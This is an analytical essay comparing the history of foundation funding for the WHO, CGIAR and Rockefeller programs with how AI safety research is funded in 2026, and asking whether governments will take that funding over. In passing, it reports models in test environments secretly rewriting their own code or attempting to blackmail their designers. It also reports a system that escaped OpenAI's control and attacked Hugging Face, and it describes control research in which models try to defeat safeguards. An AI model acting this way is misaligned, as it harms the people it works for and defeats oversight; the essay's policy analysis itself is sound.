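Staff numbers fell at about the same rate as the budget. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* reports that the WHO expected to shrink from 9,401 employees in January 2025 to 7,360 by June 2026, a drop of 22 percent. The African region expected to lose 25 percent of its staff, although its budget fell by much less.

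The damage was uneven because the United States had earmarked its money. It had financed about half of the WHO's tuberculosis programs and three-quarters of its work on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. The WHO couldn't make up the difference by moving money that another donor had given for polio.

By May 2026 the WHO had raised about 90 percent of its reduced core budget and still needed $420 million (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*). Its emergency operations, which have a separate budget, were $553 million short. The reserve that pays for the first response to an outbreak held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million.

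The losses would have been worse if members had not agreed in 2022 to raise their dues in steps, with the aim of covering half of the core budget by 2030–31. UN News (2026) reports that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, told the WHO's board in February 2026 that the increases had saved the organization from a far worse situation. He had campaigned for higher dues, but the figures support his claim. Two increases of 20 percent bring dues from $957 million in 2022–23 to about $1.38 billion, which adds roughly $420 million on paper. Without the increases, the remaining gap in May might have been twice as large.

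Part of the apparent progress toward the 50 percent target comes from the budget cut. Dues of $1.38 billion would have covered 26 percent of the original $5.3 billion budget, but they cover 33 percent of the reduced $4.2 billion budget. If nobody replaces the American share, which was about 23 percent of dues in 2022–23, dues will cover only about 25 percent of the reduced budget.

Higher dues also help only if governments pay them. Members paid about 70 percent of what they owed for 2025, leaving more than $184 million outstanding. The WHO's main penalty is to suspend a country's vote. It has suspended the US vote for the 2027 assembly, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, but the US has already left the WHO and has little reason to care about losing its vote.

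### CGIAR moves from general support to projects

CGIAR had no dues that its members could freeze. In the early years, members mostly gave each center general funds, which its director could spend on an agreed program. From the 1990s, they gave more of their money through contracts for particular projects. A 2003 World Bank evaluation found that the share of CGIAR's funding restricted in this way had grown from a little over a third in the early 1990s to more than half about ten years later.

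Project money suits crop research that produces a visible result within a few years better than work that must continue indefinitely. A three-year contract can pay to test a new maize variety in Kenya, and the donor can see whether farmers like it. Such a contract is a poor way to pay for keeping a seed collection cold or wheat resistant to rust, because the donor may have nothing to report except that the harvest did not fail.

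CGIAR tried to solve this by changing how it managed its money and centers. In 2010 it set up a common fund that let donors support the whole network, one research program or a single center. Support for the whole network gave CGIAR the most freedom, but donors kept sending much of their money to single centers or through separate contracts. The centers in Colombia and Rome later combined their management, and a plan called One CGIAR aimed to bring more of the network under common leadership.

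Shared management can reduce duplicated offices and stop two centers from competing for the same contract. But it doesn't give a director more freedom if the donors' conditions stay the same. A government that wants credit for a drought-resistant bean still has a reason to fund that specific project rather than contribute to the network's general budget.

The Gates Foundation joined the United States as one of CGIAR's leading donors during these years. When the Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, CGIAR's centers lost American projects and had to look for other money going into 2026. CGIAR had to persuade each donor separately because its members owed no dues, whereas the WHO could ask its remaining members to pay higher ones.

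CGIAR's founders avoided a treaty, while the WHO's founders planned for shared and compulsory funding. Both organizations still came to rely heavily on money that donors earmarked for particular purposes. This suggests that donors' wish to control their spending mattered more in the long run than the original rules, although the WHO's dues gave it some protection in 2025 that CGIAR lacked.

### Rockefeller, Gates and public authority

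The Rockefeller and Gates foundations both preferred technical remedies for single diseases and expected governments to share the cost, but Birn and Richter find a sharp difference between them. They argue that the Rockefeller Foundation treated health as a public responsibility and wanted one public agency to coordinate it internationally. The Gates Foundation has instead put much of its money into partnerships with their own boards, such as Gavi and the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. When Birn and Richter were writing, the Gates Foundation and a drug company had a say on the Global Fund's board, while the WHO had no vote.

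The study that BMJ Group summarizes also criticizes the Gates Foundation's influence, but it argues that the WHO came to depend on donors because its own members failed for four decades to raise dues in line with its needs. Dues were already below half of the WHO's funding in 1990, ten years before the Gates Foundation existed, so the foundation can't have caused that decline.

Governments also do most of the earmarking. Member states give more voluntary money than any other group of donors, and the share from philanthropies fell from 24 percent in 2016 to 17 percent in 2020, according to Iwunna and colleagues. Swissinfo now describes the Gates Foundation as the WHO's largest single funder, but the foundation became the largest because the United States left. Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025* puts the foundation's awards to the WHO that year at $258.6 million, compared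 with an average of about $345 million a year in 2022–23. Awards can differ from payments, since a grant can be paid out over several years, but there is no sign of a sudden increase.

The contrast with Rockefeller is weaker still if one looks at the League of Nations. A private foundation has been more important to public bodies in the past than Gates is to the WHO:

| Public body or research network | Foundation | Share of funding |
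|---|---|---|
| League of Nations health work, between the wars | Rockefeller | 30–40% |
| Four international crop centers, 1971 | Ford and Rockefeller | Up to 60% |
| CGIAR, 1972–1980 | Ford and Rockefeller | About 8% |
| WHO, 2010–2023 | Gates | 9.5% |

Birn and Richter could answer that Rockefeller supported the League's health body instead of building rivals to it. This is the strongest part of their case, because a partnership with its own board and staff, such as Gavi, can draw governments' money away from the WHO as well as add to it. Yet Gavi also expects countries to pay a growing share of their vaccine costs until its subsidy ends, much as Rockefeller did in its declining-share contracts. A public body still ends up paying the full cost, even if the WHO becomes less central.

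Gates money filled gaps in government spending, but only the ones the foundation cared about. Just 0.2 percent of its grants to the WHO went to water and sanitation, less than one would expect if it had simply funded whatever governments spent too little on. A foundation is entitled to choose, but the WHO still needs dues for everything else.

Money given to fill a gap can also create dependence. In 2017 member states noted "with great concern" how heavily the WHO relied on funding from the polio eradication program, in which Gates is a partner. If that program succeeds, its funding will shrink, and the WHO will have to find another way to pay for the staff and other resources it wants to keep. The IHD used declining-share contracts to try to avoid this problem.

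It's hard to know whether governments would have raised dues sooner if the Gates Foundation had given less. They may have felt less pressure to act while someone else was paying for vaccines. But they also kept dues frozen through the 1990s, when they couldn't rely on the foundation's money, and they agreed to the 2022 increases while it was still giving hundreds of millions of dollars. They are scheduled to vote on the next increase in May 2027.

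## Who pays for AI safety research and what governments have taken up

Governments provide most of the funding for the WHO and CGIAR, but not yet for AI safety research. Foundations, AI companies and governments all fund that research, and in 2026 a single grantmaker has been committing far more than the budgets of the main British and American government institutes.

### Foundations

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest charitable funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing more people into the field, for example through training programs). Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

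These sums are promises, and some cover several years. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, is due to receive $68 million over three years, or less than $23 million a year. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that works on keeping AI systems under control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. A smaller total for 2027 would therefore not necessarily mean that less research was being done.

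The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment theory and on using AI systems to speed up that research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs, so Resolution may not receive the full amount.

Differences in definition affect funding estimates even more than differences in timing. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That is one-fourteenth of the grantmaker's own figure for the same year. Both can be right, because the larger figure also covers security and fieldbuilding. The larger figure is more useful for judging what a government would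 have to replace if Coefficient Giving stopped funding the field, since training programs would lose money along with research. But quoting it as spending on alignment research would greatly overstate that spending.

Outsiders can't easily check either number. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 survey of the field's funders, was compiled from Coefficient Giving's public grants, without knowledge of the nonpublic total. Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

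Other foundations contribute too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund alongside Coefficient Giving as main supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Resolution, by contrast, started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder.

Coefficient Giving has also become much faster. It confirmed Resolution's $160 million six weeks after their first conversation, and it took 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. This is reasonable if very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, as Coefficient Giving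 believes it might, but the faster process also means that fewer people look for mistakes before the money goes out.

More charitable money may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, which Resolution hopes will bring an "enormous influx". Both sources would depend on the value of AI companies, so the budget for independent safety research could rise and fall with the businesses it studies.

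### AI companies

AI companies pay for safety research on their own models, but no reliable total exists for what they spend, partly because much of the work also has a commercial purpose. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one company could count the cost as safety research and another as product development.

Their contributions to outside work are easier to see, though many are in kind. Companies that sell AI models can offer credits for using them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) values these credits at up to £200 million, twice the £100 million that the state is providing. If the £200 million is a retail price, supplying the credits may cost the companies considerably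 less. The laboratory's work is biosecurity rather than AI safety research as defined here, but similar figures for safety research call for the same caution.

The companies' control of the models probably matters more than their money. A researcher who wants to know whether the newest system deceives its users needs to run that system, and some experiments also require access to its internals. Resolution expects some of the most advanced models to stay out of general release long after they are developed. Companies may refuse to share them with independent groups that lack strong security, or may be unable to share them if someone else has a say in the decision.

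Governments have already had such a say. In 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Such restrictions may be sensible for security, but they can also deny access to people trying to find a model's faults.

Outside researchers also increasingly need the companies' models as tools. Resolution plans to automate much of its research and mentions OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and run code. It originally aimed to raise $100–150 million, but expects to need far more if automation works, partly because AI companies charge for the text their models process. Some of Coefficient Giving's grants to independent researchers will therefore go to the companies whose models those researchers want to make safer.

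Resolution's founders considered joining a company, which would have given them access to models and better security. They decided against it because they wanted to be free to warn people if alignment proved very hard, and because they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them experimental. They were recruiting staff for an alternative when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress what the companies' research leaves out. OpenAI agrees at least that outside work is needed. Mia Glaese, one of its vice presidents, said in February 2026 that no organization would solve the hardest problems alone.

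### A joint program at the National Science Foundation

Five government programs come closest to taking up this work:

| Program | Who started it | Who pays | For how long | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | National Science Foundation with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | The same partners | Call for proposals now archived | Research |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | UK government | UK government | Budget planned to 2029/30 | Testing and research |
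| Alignment Project (UK-led) | AI Security Institute | Governments, companies and charities | One round so far | Research |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | ARIA, a state research agency | UK government | Agency budget planned to 2029/30 | Research |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | US government | US government | Congress decides each year | Mostly testing and standards, some research |

Only the first began as a partnership with a foundation. In 2023, after a year of negotiation, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, announced a $20 million call for research on AI safety. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mainly distributed. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. If that was the partners' whole contribution, they supplied a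 quarter of the total.

*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post announcing the call, describes Open Philanthropy's support as essential to creating it. A public thank-you to a donor is weak evidence of what NSF would have done alone. But the partnership did produce a federal call with an unusually strict definition of safety. It excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks, such as work on accuracy relabeled as safety research.

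NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards under the program. It now lists the funding opportunity as archived, so the joint program has no open call under its own name. NSF may still support such research, since safety researchers can also apply to its general programs. Unlike a declining-share contract, the partnership offered a fixed sum for research grants.

### What the UK government started

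The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its more than 100 technical staff test new models for dangerous abilities and do their own research. The institute also gives grants, and its *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 projects, each receiving up to £200,000, on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on from AI-related risks.

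The institute's budget is unusually secure for this field. DSIT (2025), a spending plan from the UK's science and technology department, gives it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. That is a cut of about 9 percent followed by a freeze, and inflation would reduce the budget's value further. The department described the money as enough to maintain current operations.

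The government then changed course in its 2026 Budget, when the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing and research. HM Treasury does not specify the period over which this money will be spent. Over four years, it would raise the institute's planned annual budget from £60 million to £90 million, and over two years it would double it. A further £40 million is for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

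The institute's largest effort to fund outside alignment research is the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. By February 2026 it had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million promised by OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first 60 projects, in eight countries, received between £50,000 and £1 million each.

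A state institute started this fund, and charities and companies joined later, which reverses the usual order. Schmidt Sciences, several smaller philanthropic funders, and the Canadian and Australian governments contributed, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic supplied computing power. The published total does not separate state money from the rest, so it does not show how much of the research British taxpayers are funding.

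About a fifth of the Alignment Project's money comes from OpenAI, whose systems are an obvious subject for alignment research. The project's expert advisory board includes Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also sits on OpenAI's board, and a scientist from Google DeepMind. These ties don't show that the companies influenced any award. A small field has few experts without such connections. Several of CGIAR's first scientific advisers similarly came from the institutions around its centers.

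The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Sixty projects of up to £1 million each can produce useful results, but a university considering a permanent post in alignment would want to know whether funding will continue after the first grants end.

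The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is another British public funder. Its Safeguarded AI program, announced in 2024, was worth £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. It pays for research rather than government testing. According to DSIT, ARIA's total budget is due to grow from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. ARIA can therefore afford to continue this work, but the budget plan does not set aside a separate amount for AI safety.

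### The American testing center

The US government created its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which officials said reflected a shift toward innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

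CAISI tests advanced models and does some research under voluntary agreements with the companies. Neither the government nor the companies have to follow its advice. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Unpublished tests can still help officials, but other researchers can't check or build on them.

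CAISI's funding is equally fragile. Congress gave it $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes Congress's instructions, which set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work but allowed only "up to" $10 million of it to go through CAISI.

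A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million. Legal status may matter as much as the money, because it would be harder for a president to rename or sideline an agency whose duties Congress had defined.

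The yearly figures, by payer, look like this:

| Payer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, commitments | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| AI Security Institute, budget | Not included in the plan | £66 million (2025/26) | £60 million (2026/27), plus part of £120 million |
| CAISI, funding | $10 million | $10 million | About $15 million |
| AI companies, own research | No reliable total | No reliable total | No reliable total |

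The two institutes' 2026 budgets come to roughly $95 million before the British increase, at about $1.33 to the pound, the rate Transformer used in 2025. That is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it sets multi-year commitments against single-year budgets and leaves out ARIA, NSF and every other country. But the omitted government funding would have to be very large for governments to come out ahead.

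### Taking over a program and starting one

No government has yet taken over AI safety research from foundations the way Brazil took over the yellow fever service. The British and American governments created new institutes alongside the organizations that foundations support, and Coefficient Giving increased its commitments after these institutes opened.

A foundation could still have influenced the decision to create the two institutes, for example by paying for research that officials read or by supporting people who later advised ministers. Such influence would resemble the Rockefeller Foundation's on the WHO and be just as hard to prove. Senior staff at both institutes have often come from companies. The AI Security Institute has hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on aligning OpenAI's models.

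Lawmakers asking for more money have pointed to accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a system that then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Obernolte cited the disclosure that same week in arguing for a larger CAISI. An accident can persuade a government that a problem exists without showing which research would help, so it may lead to more testing and investigation before more alignment research.

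The clearest move between a government and a foundation's grantee has been in the opposite direction from Soper's. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, and several of its alignment researchers left to found Resolution with staff from Timaeus, a research nonprofit. Irving's team had run the Alignment Project, which had £27 million to distribute. Resolution's $160 million grant is worth more than four times that amount and about twice the institute's planned budget for a year.

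The institute still has its testing staff and has more money than before, so Resolution did not take over a state program. But the government lost some of the people best able to judge alignment research, and it will have to compete for replacements with Resolution, which promises pay well above academic and nonprofit levels. The American government has the same problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty".

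## What the Rockefeller history predicts for AI safety research, and what it does not

People who cite the Rockefeller programs in support of funding AI safety research rely on an argument with five premises:

1. Some gifts that looked speculative when donors made them went on to do enormous good.
2. Foundations can make such gifts more easily than governments or companies can.
3. One great success can make up for many failures.
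4. AI safety research is an opportunity of this kind.
5. Once the work has proved itself, governments will pay for it.

The first three come from Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay on hits-based giving. It illustrates the third with two hypothetical $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a donor should have no general preference for the safe one. The essay's examples are the Green Revolution, Katharine McCormick's funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill, and the conservative legal movement in the United States. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Risk and Reward in the Climate Era* similarly recalls six researchers who died studying yellow fever and acknowledges that not every bet succeeded.

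Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, supplied the fourth premise the same year in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called the cause extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. Cari Tuna, who co-founded the organization, restated the argument in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She added that companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable but no comparable reasons to deploy it safely.

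None of these texts contains a promise that a government will take over. The fifth premise comes instead from the political theorist Rob Reich, who defends foundations as a source of experiments. His example is Andrew Carnegie's public libraries, and the John Locke Foundation's *Foundations and the State* (2017) quotes him as saying they are "now an ordinary public expense". But he also calls foundations plutocratic and asks whether they can serve democratic ends anyway, according to Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*.

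FreakTakes' *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* comes closest to combining the premises. It urges the OpenAI Foundation to imitate Warren Weaver, who took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. Weaver put about 80 percent of the division's budget into molecular biology for roughly two decades, then turned to crop research, trusting other funders to continue his work. The essay is mostly about creating new scientific fields, not AI safety, and Weaver's "follow-on funders" did not have to be governments.

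### How much the premises can bear

The first premise holds, but in a weaker form. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Averting Millions of Deaths by Starvation* says that the foundation spent $600 million on the Green Revolution over 50 years and that the work may have saved up to a billion people. No study supports the figure of a billion. Better evidence comes from the estimate that CGIAR's research returned about ten times its cost, or perhaps four times if national breeding programs would have produced most of the gains anyway.

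The smaller numbers matter for the third premise. Tuna says that a portfolio with one such success "would still be extraordinary" even if other bets failed. If one success had saved a billion lives, a donor could accept almost any number of failures. But if one of ten equally expensive programs returns 10 to 1 and the other nine achieve nothing, the portfolio only breaks even. At 4 to 1, it loses money. The foundation's first spending on wheat probably returned more than CGIAR's average, because it captured the easiest gains. So the argument still works, but a donor has to count the failures.

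The second premise is roughly right, though governments sometimes gamble too. Brazil paid most of the cost of Soper's campaign against *Anopheles gambiae* when many experts doubted that anyone could eradicate a malaria mosquito.

The fourth premise was truer in 2016 than it is now, because other donors and a few governments have since entered the field. Open Philanthropy warns in its essay that a donor who funds something that would suit another funder may only be moving "a little more quickly" than the other would have. The same problem arose with the county health departments.

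The fifth premise is the most doubtful. In *Funding Conventional Wisdom*, a reply to Reich, the education historian Diane Ravitch (2013) wrote that for decades foundations took risks and ran pilot projects that spurred governments to act, but that in education this had changed about a dozen years earlier. Whether the premise holds for AI safety depends on whether the conditions under which governments took over in the past also apply there.

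### Seven conditions for a handover

The Rockefeller cases suggest seven conditions that make a handover easier, though none guarantees one and each has a case that fits it badly. The last two columns of the table give the author's judgment of how well two kinds of AI safety research meet each condition in late 2026.

| Condition | A case that supports it | A case that strains it | Evaluations | Alignment theory |
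|---|---|---|---|---|
| A result outsiders can see | Farmers could weigh the new wheat against the old | US counties paid for health departments, whose main product was illness that never happened | Partly met | Not met |
| Low cost | The crop centers' deficit was small change for aid agencies | Brazil paid heavily to fight *gambiae* from the first year | Met | Met for now |
| Freedom to copy | Farmers could save seed and sell it to neighbors | Egypt had Soper's manual and still needed his colleagues | Partly met | Mostly met |
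| A public agency able to receive it | Brazil's health authorities absorbed the yellow fever service | No agency existed for the crop centers, so donors invented CGIAR | Met in Britain, doubtful in the US | Doubtful |
| A motive of the state's own | India was tired of depending on American wheat | CGIAR's donors paid for harvests in other countries | Met | Weak |
| Trained people | Mexican agronomists staffed their country's new institute | A nurse trained for Portugal ended up in demand at the WHO | Partly met | Weak |
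| A planned exit | Brazil took over yellow fever control about when Soper expected | Ford and Rockefeller were still paying into CGIAR years after its founding | Not met | Not met |

Two columns are necessary because "AI safety research" covers work that an official would judge in very different ways.

### Showing a problem and showing a remedy

A hookworm dispensary used a microscope to show farmers the problem and thymol to show them the remedy. An AI evaluation can show the problem, but it leaves the model unchanged. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that models in artificial test environments have secretly rewritten their own code or tried to blackmail their designers. A minister doesn't need to understand machine learning to find that alarming.

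Reassuring results are harder to interpret than alarming ones, which is why Soper did not rely on his inspectors' reports that they had found no larvae. A model that passes a safety test may be safe, but the test may have been easy, or the model may behave differently in use.

Alignment theory has a worse problem. If it works, an advanced system does what its developers intended, and nobody can point to the catastrophe that the research prevented. County commissioners had a milder form of this problem with health departments. Economists could eventually compare infant deaths in counties with and without a health department, but they can't compare our world with one that had no alignment research.

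Some research falls in between. Redwood Research works on control, which means safeguards designed to hold even when a model tries to defeat them. Researchers can instruct a model to try, then count how often it succeeds. That gives officials a number they can look at today, though it understates the risk if the model's attempts are weak.

What governments have adopted so far fits this ordering. Coefficient Giving reports that national AI safety institutes use two sets of tests it helped pay for, Cybench for hacking skills and LAB-Bench for biological research. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute now works on control as well. Coefficient Giving is describing its own grants, so it probably picked flattering examples, but an institute's use of a test is still better evidence of uptake than a minister's praise.

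The British government's Alignment Project is an exception because it pays for research whose results no voter will see. If Britain makes the project permanent, the first condition matters less than the table implies.

### The conditions governments control

Money is not the main obstacle at present. The British and American institutes together cost less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and either government could afford that much. But nobody knows what alignment research will cost in 2031, particularly if AI systems do much of the work and AI companies charge for their use, whereas a government that signed a declining-share contract knew what its health unit would cost in the fifth year.

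A published test can spread as freely as wheat seed, but an institute needs the company's cooperation to use it on an unreleased model. The hookworm campaign likewise needed planters' cooperation to get privies built. Soper's inspectors in Brazil had legal authority, which the American testing center lacks. Legal authority might be worth adding as an eighth condition.

Governments have their own reasons to support some AI safety research. A model that can break into computer networks threatens them directly, so they will want to test for that ability whatever foundations do. Alignment theorists worry about a very capable system pursuing aims nobody gave it, which seemed a more remote danger to most officials until the incidents of 2026. Governments' own motives can also lead a program away from the donor's purpose, so a donor who hopes they will fund alignment may find that they fund cybersecurity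 and call it alignment.

The supply of trained people may be worse than the reported figures suggest. MATS, a research training program, reports that 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety and security, including in the US government. BlueDot Impact has trained more than 4,500 people, some of whom now work at the UK institute. These figures come from Coefficient Giving. MATS at least tracks its alumni, but companies also hire them and pay more than ministries do. The IHD had the same problem with its fellows.

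### An exit without a date

AI safety research is furthest from meeting the last of the seven conditions. Rose told governments from the start that his help was temporary. Coefficient Giving is still speeding up, and says that its staff's time is the main limit on its impact.

Atlantic Philanthropies, by contrast, planned its exit. It intended to close by 2020, and as closure approached it formally agreed with the Northern Ireland Assembly to expand services it had paid nonprofits to provide and to move them into ordinary public provision. *Partnership With Government* (2017) describes the agreement as the foundation's exit strategy. The closing date gave both sides a reason to settle who would pay for the services next.

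Two features of AI safety funding point weakly in the same direction. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees want no single donor to provide most of their money. As a result, a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, to give about a dollar more. This resembles the American offer of a dollar for every three that others gave to CGIAR, and it rewards organizations for finding new donors. Tuna also told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz are approaching a rate of spending that would eventually use up their money, though she named no year.

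But the successors now in sight are other philanthropists. Coefficient Giving says it is preparing grantees for a possible wave of new charitable money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million in 2026, after nothing in 2025, and that Longview Philanthropy will go from $60 million to $350 million. This makes it less urgent for governments to take over the funding, because an institute with three rich donors has little reason to spend years seeking money from a finance ministry. CGIAR's founders, by contrast, went to governments after two foundations had reached their funding limit.

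Even a good exit would leave work for private donors. Open Society Foundations calls it a "myth" that organizations ever become independent of their funders, and argues that a donor who leaves should expect to keep holding governments to their obligations. Such pressure might have helped the WHO, whose member states froze its dues for decades.

### Old delays and new forecasts

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, according to Tuna. The table shows when three intervals from the Rockefeller history would end if counted from 2015 and from 2026, when the largest grants began.

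| Interval | Length | Counted from 2015 | Counted from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation's international health service to the WHO, 1913–1948 | 35 years | 2050 | 2061 |
| The Mexican crop program to CGIAR, 1943–1971 | 28 years | 2043 | 2054 |
| IRRI to CGIAR, 1960–1971 | 11 years | 2026 | 2037 |

The fast forecasts leave little time for any of this. Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now think transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, could arrive within a few years. In its 2025 appeal to donors, it said that many expected systems smarter than humans within a decade, or by about 2035. Under either forecast, only the shortest interval counted from 2015 ends before the AI arrives. That interval ends this year, and no government has taken over the field.

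If progress is slow and such systems don't arrive until around 2050, a field that began in 2015 has time for a transfer that takes as long as the crop program's, and even the longest interval just fits. The history therefore leaves plenty of room for success under this forecast, although it predicts failure under the faster one.

These intervals are not general rules. The first spans a world war and ends with the founding of an organization that governments would have created anyway. The second includes 17 years before IRRI opened, when the work was mostly aimed at feeding Mexico and there was no international network to hand over. The remaining 11 years are the fairest comparison for a set of research institutes looking for new funders, and CGIAR's donors acted within about two years of the first Bellagio meeting.

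Governments acted faster still in emergencies. Brazil created a malaria service in 1938, the year of the epidemic. The speed of a handover seems to depend more on how frightened or embarrassed the government is than on how long a foundation has been demonstrating its program. This is an inference from a handful of cases, but it also fits the Social Security Act.

A slow transfer would also be riskier for AI safety than for mosquito control. Soper's methods remained useful because *Anopheles gambiae* bred in the same sort of pools in 1943 as in 1930, but a safety technique that works on a model from 2026 may be useless on one from 2030. If a government spends ten years negotiating for a finished technique, the technique could be obsolete when it arrives. The government would do better to take over the ability to produce new techniques, as Mexico did when it absorbed the foundation's breeders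 and kept them breeding rust-resistant crops.

A donor who believes the fast forecasts can decide to pay for everything until the dangerous period is over. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for short timelines, although it thinks most of its work is also worth doing on longer ones. Such a donor's strategy doesn't require a handover, but it does require governments and companies to copy the methods in time. The intervals in the table give little indication of how long copying takes, and it can be much faster than a handover.

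### Why famous successes give no base rate

All of these comparisons start from programs that became famous, so we can't use them to estimate what share of promising programs are ever handed over. A donor deciding whether to count on a handover would rather know that share.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, ran into this problem when he studied a casebook of 100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives since 1900, which included no failures for comparison. The casebook would be the same whether foundations had tried 200 programs of similar ambition and half succeeded, or had tried 10,000 and one in a hundred succeeded.

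Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay concedes in a footnote that its three examples may suffer from survivorship bias, but argues that they don't come from a huge pool, because anyone listing the most prominent philanthropists interested in those issues would probably have named these donors in advance. This is a fair answer to whether prominent donors sometimes achieve great things, but it doesn't address handovers to governments. Of the three examples, only the Green Revolution ended with governments paying for most of the work. The pill became a commercial product, and the conservative legal movement was never meant to become a public service.

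FreakTakes' statistic about Weaver has a similar flaw. Of 18 Nobel Prizes awarded for molecular biology by 1965, 15 went to people the Rockefeller Foundation had supported, on average about two decades earlier. The statistic starts from the winners, so we can't tell from it how many other grantees produced nothing of note. And if one foundation pays for much of a small field, it will have supported most of the prizewinners whether or not its officers chose grantees well.

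More worryingly, the later cases in Karnofsky's notes impressed him less often. Of the 100 cases, 9 of the 22 early ones (41 percent) were among the 14 that impressed him most, compared with 5 of the 78 that dated from after 1950 (6 percent). His judgments were impressionistic, and older programs have had longer to show results. His own explanation is that governments have since taken on more of this work. American public spending on health rose from 0.26 percent of national income in 1902 to 7.06 percent in 2009, so a foundation now has fewer obvious gaps to fill. He also noticed that pilots for government programs had become rarer among the successes.

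Governments spent very little on AI safety before 2023, so the crowding that Karnofsky describes had not happened yet. In this respect AI safety looks more like health in 1909 than health today, which counts in favor of the precedent.

A base rate requires a set of programs chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied such a set in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, though in a minor area of government. They followed up 73 randomized trials in which 30 US cities had tested nudges, small changes to letters and other messages meant to influence what residents do. The cities adopted the tested version in 27 percent of cases.

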